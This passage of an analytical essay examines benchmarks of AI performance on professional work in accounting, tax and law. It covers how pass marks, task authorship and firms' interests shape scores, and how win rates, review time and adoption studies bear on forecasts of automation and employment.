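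When Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* launched in July 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria. The top score is now 71.5%, but on 100 tasks instead of the original 160, so better models may not account for the whole rise. Mercor produced both sets of tasks for the same kind of work and scored both by criteria met, so the simplification probably explains much of the difference.

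The full test is also harder than the 599 candidate tasks the accountants first wrote. Leading models scored consistently high on those, so Benchek and colleagues kept only the companies on whose tasks the models scored lowest. They also removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information. AI could have scored much higher if the team had kept all of the accountants' tasks.

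Human performance varies at least as much. As a quality check, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of the full tasks to independent experts who had never seen them. Their answers matched the reference answers on 273 of 276 criteria (99%), while Barton's accountants averaged 37% on easier versions of the tasks. The experts in the quality check may have had more experience, more time or a stronger reason to be careful. AI is far ahead of Barton's accountants and well behind those in the quality check, so "parity with accountants" means little without specifying which accountants and under what conditions.

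### Tax and the effect of the pass mark

Surge AI built *DAYJOB: Tax* around problems that clients don't know to raise. In one assignment, a company that services silos assumes it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log in the files shows its crews working in five states, which may mean it owes tax in all of them. In another, the agent must read a photo of a handwritten receipt and work out how the purchases affect the client's inventory. The median assignment has 30 files and the largest has 123.

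Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6% and Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. These percentages are consistent with each model making five attempts at each of the 50 assignments. If so, Sonnet 5.5 passed four more attempts out of 250 than Opus 5.5.

Results are very different when tax questions come without the messy files. In September 2026, Muse Spark 1.2 had the top score on Vals AI's *TaxEval*, a set of tax questions and answers, with 80.4%.

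AI's scores on these tests depend heavily on how strictly the work is marked. An attempt at DAYJOB: Tax passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. On APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria, but it met all of them in only 9.5% of single attempts and solved only 1.9% of the tasks in all eight of its attempts. With a similarly strict pass mark, the two tests give almost the same result, so there is little sign that the tax assignments are harder than the bookkeeping in APEX-Accounting. The strict pass mark also means that AI's fall from 80% to 11% can't be attributed to unasked questions and messy records alone.

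The benchmarks also test different work. APEX-Accounting leaves out tax and audit, according to *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting* (Kern, Bennett and colleagues, 2026).

### Law

In GDPval, lawyers were not among the two occupations with Claude Opus 4.1's highest win rates or the three with its lowest, so its win rate on their tasks was between 17% and 76%. We would learn little more from the exact figure, because its interval extends about 43 points either way.

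The legal AI company Harvey has a much larger test, with 1,749 tasks built by attorneys in 24 practice areas, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. It scores finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the highest score as of late 2026, at 27.4%, plus or minus 5.4 points. That margin is too wide for a score based on all 1,749 tasks. If it is a standard 95% interval, the score comes from at most about 260 tasks, which would still be far more than GDPval's five published legal tasks.

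Gemini 4 Argon does much better on two other tests that include legal work, scoring 82.4% on APEX-Agents and 81.1% on APEX-1, though neither figure is for law alone. Corporate lawyers, investment bankers and consultants wrote the APEX-Agents tasks (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026, *APEX-Agents*). APEX-1 covers four jobs, including associate at a large law firm (Mercor, *Benchmarking methodology*).

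The scoring rule probably explains much of this gap too. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* defines the main APEX-Agents score as the average share of criteria met. Harvey's test appears to count only tasks that pass outright, since its leader scores 27.4%. The kinds of task may also differ. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) found the tasks in both GDPval and APEX-Agents well defined and relatively self-contained.

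RedlineBench, another test on Mercor's site, covers negotiation, which GDPval excludes. Grok 4.7 has the best score, at 49.5%. The test's 140 tasks come from only three contract negotiations, so whoever wrote those three scenarios greatly influenced the result.

### Interests, pass marks and authors

Each of these firms sells something that a particular kind of score would help to sell.

| Test | Who stands to gain | Best score, late 2026 | What the score counts |
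|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified accounting tasks | Mercor (training data and experts) | 100% | Criteria met |
| APEX-Accounting | Mercor, and Ramp (software for accountants) | 71.5% | Criteria met |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Surge AI (training data and model training) | 10.8% | Attempts meeting 95% of criteria |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor | 84.2% | Criteria met |
| Harvey's legal test | Harvey (legal AI) | 27.4% | Probably tasks passed outright |

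A low score suggests that models need more training, which benefits Mercor and Surge AI. Mercor offers more than 50,000 ready-made tasks for licence, and Surge AI advertises how its training improved one of NVIDIA's models. Ramp developed the evaluation system behind APEX-Accounting while building Stack, its own AI platform for accountants. OpenAI sells models, so it benefits from high scores. These interests could easily influence which tasks a firm keeps and where it sets the pass mark, even if every task is sound. But they don't explain everything, since Mercor also published the study in which AI easily beat the accountants.

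The profession-by-profession comparisons show that accounting, tax and law have no single AI score. But they don't isolate the effect of who wrote the tasks, because the pass marks, the selection for difficulty and often the models also differed.

The fairest test so far of how task authors affect scores is Mercor's extended version of GDPval, because it keeps the 44 occupations and changes who writes the tasks. By late 2026, Mercor listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on 213 public tasks and 75.8% on 132 of its own. The five leading models scored between 9.5 and 17.9 points lower on Mercor's tasks, a smaller gap than in September. With the same assumed standard deviation of 0.35, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about eight points. As with the earlier results, harder tasks or training on the public ones could explain part of the gap. Mercor wrote only three tasks per occupation,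 too few to show which occupations the change of author affected most.

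## What the scores can say about automation

Soon after GDPval came out, Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, took its results as a sign of how well AI systems could "plug into" 44 economic niches, and predicted that "extremely strange things" would happen to the economy. Getting from a win rate to a prediction like that takes four steps:

1. From a deliverable to a task. The work has to be usable where somebody needs it, and still worth having after someone has checked and repaired it.
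2. From tasks to a job. AI also has to do the parts of the job that nobody tested, or the employer has to manage without them.
3. From a job to adoption. Employers and workers have to find the AI worth using.
4. From adoption to employment. Employers have to respond by hiring fewer people, rather than by selling more or giving the same staff different work.

A win rate is direct evidence for only part of the first step.

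### What a win on one task supports

Hua and colleagues propose a way to find the strongest claim a score can support. Test builders should state what kind of work the test represents, what materials, tools and role the AI receives, and exactly what the graders score. Any claim that goes beyond these three things needs other evidence.

Hua and colleagues examine a GDPval compliance task in which the AI plays a federal grants manager and has to build a tool for assessing how risky grant applicants are. They class the task as inspection (checking something against rules) and design, but hesitate to count it as record-keeping because nobody updates an official record during the test. A win therefore supports the claim that AI can produce a specified compliance document from a fixed brief, but not that it can administer grants, since the test doesn't include reviewing applications with the tool,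 approving them, or filing and auditing the results.

Two risk tools can look equally sound on paper while one flags the wrong applicants, and an hour of grading may not reveal which. This supports a standard that may seem too strict, given that a grants manager would presumably welcome a good tool and the human expert's version went unused too.

Hua and colleagues conclude that claims about productivity or safety in a particular organisation need evidence from actual use. They also admit that studies of deployed systems are local, expensive and often private, and that the results depend on training and reorganisation as well as on the model. A public test at least lets anyone compare two models on the same work.

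### Checking and repairing the work

Constellation Research's *Why CxOs, enterprises need to follow OpenAI’s GDPval LLM benchmark* quotes OpenAI's statement that models complete GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts. OpenAI added that these figures cover only the model's running time and the bill for using it. Patwardhan and colleagues also made a more realistic calculation, in which a professional asks the model for the work, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

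$$E[T] = M + R + (1-w)H ,$$

where $M$ is the model's running time, $R$ the time to review its work, $w$ its win rate and $H$ the time the professional would need without AI.

In the gold subset, $H$ averages 404 minutes and $R$ averages 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals if nobody checks its work, so $M$ is about 4.5 minutes. Its win rate was 39%, which gives

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes.}$$

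The professional saves 44 minutes on a task that takes nearly seven hours, so the work goes 1.12 times as fast, not 90 times. The cost saving is slightly larger, at a factor of 1.18.

Using the model saves time only if $wH$ is greater than $M + R$, so the break-even win rate is

$$w = \frac{M+R}{H} = \frac{113.5}{404} \approx 28\%.$$

GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, was well below this, and trying it first would have made the professionals slower.

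Review also limits how much a better model can help. With GPT-5.5's reported score of 84.9% and the other numbers unchanged, the work would go 2.3 times faster. Even a model that won every comparison would make it only 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking the output. Larger savings require shorter reviews or none, and skipping review exposes the employer to rare but costly errors.

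Some of the assumptions disadvantage the AI. The 109 minutes come from graders who were seeing the task for the first time, compared at least two deliverables and had to justify their ranking. A professional checking one draft of a familiar job should be quicker. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work.

The most pessimistic assumption is that the professional must redo every task the model loses. Many of GPT-5's losing deliverables were usable but weaker than the expert's, and only about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use or worse. If the professional redid only those, the expected time would be about 186 minutes, and even with GPT-5 the professional would work more than twice as fast. The time saved depends as much on whether an employer needs work as good as an experienced expert's, or just good enough to send, as on whether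 the model is GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

Another simplification favours the AI. The published savings are calculated from the overall averages for $w$ and $H$, but models won less often on longer tasks, which also take more time to redo. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and GPT-5 wins 50% of comparisons on them, while the other half take 688 minutes and it wins 28%. The averages are still 39% and 404 minutes, but the expected time rises from 360 minutes to 391, which cuts the saving from 44 minutes to 13.

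Trying again before giving up helps less than one might hope. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would make the work 1.39 times faster if the professional kept asking for new attempts until one was satisfactory. In that calculation each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. In *Joules-to-GDP*, which tested the open-weight model GLM 5.2 on the same 220 tasks, a second attempt raised the value of the successfully completed work by only 16%, and four attempts raised it by 26%. A model that fails a task once will often fail it again. (Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a real user would correct the instructions between attempts, which should help.)

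### How long the work takes people

The saving also depends heavily on $H$, which has no agreed value. Task authors reported how long each job had taken, and reviewers from their occupation corrected times that looked wrong, but nobody timed the original work. Patwardhan and colleagues give two averages for the gold subset, 404 minutes in the cost analysis and 9.49 hours (569 minutes) in the table of task statistics, without explaining the difference.

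For *Joules-to-GDP*, the data company Snorkel AI later had other experts do the same 220 tasks. Their median time was 2.34 hours, less than half the original median of 5.0 hours. The next table shows how much this difference could matter if the review time stays at 109 minutes and the model's running time at 4.5 minutes.

| Human time per task | Break-even win rate | Speed-up at 39% (GPT-5) | Speed-up at 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
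|---|---|---|---|
| 569 minutes | 20% | 1.24 | 2.9 |
| 404 minutes | 28% | 1.12 | 2.3 |
| 140 minutes | 81% | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The bottom row, in which GPT-5 makes the professional considerably slower and GPT-5.5 barely helps, is too pessimistic. Its 140 minutes is a median, while the other two times are means, which a few very long tasks pull upwards. If the new times are as skewed as the old ones, their mean would be about 4.4 hours and the break-even rate about 43%. The row also keeps the review at 109 minutes, which makes little sense for a 140-minute task. If the review shrank in proportion to the task, the break-even rate would be about 30%, close to the original figure.

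The experts may disagree about the times because they did different work. A task author remembers the whole job, including the emails and searching that came before the writing, while the later experts received a finished brief with the files attached. If that explains the gap, 5.0 hours is a fair estimate for the original job and 2.34 hours for the test task. Valuing the AI's output at 5.0 hours would then credit it with work the author did while preparing the brief. The later experts may also have been faster or less thorough.

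Parity with unaided professionals also becomes less relevant to automation as more professionals use AI. In *Joules-to-GDP*, other experts did the same tasks with AI chatbots, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work only about half as often as it did that of unaided experts. The assisted experts also took about 23% less time, although the uncertainty range includes no saving. The exact numbers are uncertain because a model did the judging and different people did the two sets of work, but the direction is plausible. If both figures carried over to GPT-5.5, its speed-up over a professional who already uses AI would be about 1.1 instead of 2.3.

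### A survey of thousands of tasks

GDPval's 220 graded tasks are a narrow base for forecasts about work in general. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered far more of the economy by having a model write the tasks. The MIT FutureTech team started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and kept the 63% for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, about 150 words long, and checked that every example needed only a written answer and contained all the necessary information.

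The team recruited workers online who had at least six months' experience in their occupation. Each worker chose a task from a list for their occupation, confirmed that the example was realistic and representative, and rated five answers on a nine-point scale as a manager would see them. The workers didn't know that AI had written the answers. A score of 7 meant the answer was just good enough to use without edits, an 8 meant it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better than an average worker's.

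By July 2026 the team had 60,845 ratings on 6,648 O\*NET tasks. The 41 models, released between June 2023 and August 2025, gave a sufficient answer 60% of the time, at least an average one 49.7%, and a superior one 27%. Sufficient answers ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation and repair, where the sample excludes the physical part of the job. Longer tasks were only slightly harder, with a success rate about 6.6 points lower for tasks that take people ten times as long.

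Mertens and colleagues see AI progress as a "rising tide", with gains in many kinds of work at once rather than sudden mastery of one group of tasks after another. For tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They forecast rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on task length.

The forecast assumes that the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each year. A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and 70% means 2.33 to 1, so the odds grew by a factor of about 1.42 a year. Another four and a half years at that pace would bring them to about 11.5 to 1, or 92%. The team calls its forecast an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. Its estimates have also changed as the data grew. In the March version, with 17,000 ratings on just over 3,000 tasks, Mertens and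 colleagues forecast success rates of 80% to 95% by 2029. They also estimated that the length of task AI could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months. By July, that estimate had fallen to 2.7 months. The models were largely the same, so the change came from the extra ratings, not faster progress. The team prefers to measure progress by success rates, because the doubling time becomes misleadingly short when task length makes little difference to success.

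This study largely removes one kind of selection by task authors, since no professional decided which past project to submit. But GPT-5 wrote the tasks and was also one of the models tested, and a task that a model can describe in 150 words may be easy for models. The workers also chose which tasks to rate. Mertens and colleagues still required every task to be self-contained, as OpenAI did, which excluded tasks that depend on knowing the client.

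The time estimates are harder to accept. Workers estimated that the average task takes a person more than ten hours, but the models' answers were limited to 700 words, and most were much shorter. Few ten-hour jobs produce only a page and a half of text and no files. Workers may have estimated the time for the full job that the example came from, while the models had to write only the part that fit within the word limit. That would help explain why task length made so little difference, although the team attributes the contrast with earlier research mainly to the wider variety of work it tested.

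The MIT survey and GDPval also produced quite different scores for the same generation of models. In late 2025 the best models gave a sufficient answer more than 70% of the time in the MIT survey, while GPT-5 won or tied 39% of its GDPval comparisons. The survey's standard is the minimum a manager would accept, and GDPval's is a specific expert's finished work. A forecast that "AI will do 90% of tasks" therefore means little unless it specifies which standard the AI has to meet.

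### When the rest of the job becomes the bottleneck

AI can do well on separate tasks and still leave most of a job to people. A lawyer might spend 40% of her time drafting and 60% on untested work, finding out what clients need. If AI makes the drafting 2.3 times faster, the whole job takes 77% as long as before, and she can serve about 29% more clients. Even if drafting took no time, she could serve only 67% more, because the other work would still take as long as before.

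The economist Joshua Gans has argued that this remaining work becomes the bottleneck, and that adding up automatable tasks therefore overstates how many workers AI will displace. When the parts of a job depend on one another, doing one part well raises the value of the others. A perfect contract is worth little if the lawyer misunderstood the client, so automating the drafting makes her understanding of the client more valuable. Mertens and colleagues, drawing on work by Autor and Thompson, make the related point that automating some of a job's tasks can raise or lower wages, depending on how much expertise those tasks required.

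On this view, tests written as self-contained briefs systematically overstate how ready AI is to replace people, because they measure the part of the job that is about to become cheap and leave out the part that will limit output. The coverage limits worked out earlier concern how much of the work AI could do, but a small untested part can matter far more than its share of hours if everything else has to wait for it.

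Bottlenecks don't protect workers forever. A lawyer whose remaining task is talking to clients is in a strong position until AI can do that too, and then little of the job is left. Employment could hold steady while AI improves at nine tasks out of ten, then fall quickly once it can do the tenth. Steady progress on tasks can therefore still bring abrupt changes in jobs, which weakens the reassurance that Mertens and colleagues draw from their "rising tide" of AI progress.

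### Do better scores lead to more use?

In a December 2026 study, OpenAI economists Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar tested whether GDPval gains correlate with anything outside the test. They compared 19 kinds of department among OpenAI's business customers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The newest models' share of use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the relevant GDPval work, with a correlation of 0.34.

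Differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth (the square of that correlation). With only 19 departments, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so it could easily be due to chance. It could also be real but indirect, because OpenAI might train its models hardest on the work its customers already want, which would raise both the scores and the usage. The economists describe benchmarks as potentially useful for forecasting usage but far from a full account of it.

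This study also measures a modest outcome, which is how much existing OpenAI customers used the company's larger models. Between April and November, weekly requests to those models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose 1.4-fold. That growth is fast, but a user who sends more requests may be delegating whole tasks or just asking more questions.

Use can differ widely even when the technology is the same. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's agent for coding and other computer work. Outside the company, adoption was lower and more uneven, although the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's staff are not typical users, because they know the product and don't have to persuade a cautious legal department to allow it. A win rate would not reflect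 either advantage.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of US workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which they used AI for. They then compared the answers with several AI exposure scores. Individual scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, and between 7% and 44% of the differences between tasks.

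Clerical workers use AI less than the scores predict, perhaps because of limited technical skills or rules about compliance and private data. Workers with a lot of autonomy use it more than predicted. This is a problem for forecasts based on GDPval, because employees may be least free to delegate the work AI does best in tests. Shipping and inventory clerks, for example, were among Claude Opus 4.1's strongest occupations in 2025.

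Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six occupations and no tasks had rates above 70%. People with the same job and tasks often differ in whether they use AI, so even a perfect measure of what AI can do in each occupation would leave much of its use unexplained. The gap between what AI can do and what workers use it for may gradually close with experience, since workers who had used AI for longer also used it for more of their tasks.

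### From use to employment

Adoption doesn't necessarily reduce employment. If the lawyer can serve 29% more clients and the firm attracts that many more, perhaps by lowering its fees, it needs as many lawyers as before. If the number of clients stays the same, it needs about 23% fewer hours of lawyers' time. We can't tell from a comparison of two contracts how many more contracts people would buy at a lower price.

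Research on young workers' employment in 2026 has produced mixed results, and one reason may be that economists have to decide which occupations count as exposed to AI. Bick and colleagues criticise the common method of inferring exposure from chatbot logs. The software that sorts the conversations usually has no data on the user's occupation, so it puts many conversations into generic categories. It classed more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that task. A study that labels the wrong occupations as exposed could miss a real effect or find one in the wrong place.

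Win rates by occupation could in principle do better, because they measure performance directly. A researcher could check whether the 2025 win rates for GDPval's 44 occupations predicted adoption or hiring a year later. Bick and colleagues have published adoption rates by occupation, so part of the data is available. OpenAI's study is a step toward this test, but it uses departments instead of occupations and measures usage instead of jobs.

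The small number of tasks would make such a study difficult. If $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the true win rates across occupations and $\sigma_e$ that of the chance error in each, random error shrinks a true correlation $r$ to about

$$r \times \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}} .$$

With five tasks per occupation and the spread between tasks assumed earlier, $\sigma_e$ is 0.35/√5, or about 0.16. If $\sigma_t$ is 0.15, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. With 44 occupations, a correlation below about 0.30 can't be distinguished from chance, so the study might barely detect a fairly strong relationship and would probably miss a weaker one. Using all 30 tasks per occupation would raise the expected correlation to 0.46. The same kind of error may have weakened the correlation in OpenAI's study, which is a reason not to dismiss it.

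### The case for treating scores as an early warning

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that testing what models can do gives earlier notice of economic change than adoption rates or GDP growth, which lag because technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. They did not present GDPval as a forecast of employment. An early warning can be useful even if it is exaggerated, provided that the real changes follow.

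One argument for this reading is that employers can supply the missing context. A firm that stands to save a lot of money can write that context down, give the AI its archives and divide the work differently. Hua and colleagues note as a limitation that a test built around existing ways of working may be a poor guide once AI changes them. Such a test can understate what AI will do as well as overstate it. Epoch AI, for instance, has already partly automated one chart-making step. The MIT team, which also put all the information in the prompt, cautions that supplying it in practice may be difficult, costly or restricted by regulation, so that some tasks can't feasibly be automated.

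The other argument is that scores are rising quickly. The top reported GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 84.9% in about seven months, or more than five points a month. In the earlier example, task authors' preference for easily specified work inflated a win rate by 11 points. If scores kept rising at the GDPval pace, AI would make up that difference in about two months. This estimate is optimistic, because a change of graders could account for some of the rise, and it assumes that AI improves as quickly at the work that task authors leave out. The Remote Labor Index gives some support for that assumption, because scores on its freelance projects also rose quickly from a very low start. But those projects also came with complete briefs, so they can't show whether AI is getting better at finding out what a client wants.

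The two readings therefore differ mainly on the untested work and how much it would cost employers to turn it into the tested kind. Each could be right about different occupations. A bookkeeping firm can probably put most of what its staff know about a client into a file, but a hospital would struggle to record a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse.

A warning also has to specify which occupations will be affected and how soon. GDPval grades only five tasks per occupation, so a high score can't reliably show whether AI is about to change the occupation or the five tasks happened to be easy. Precedents for the timing vary widely. Electricity took decades, while OpenAI's business customers more than tripled their use of its largest models in seven months.
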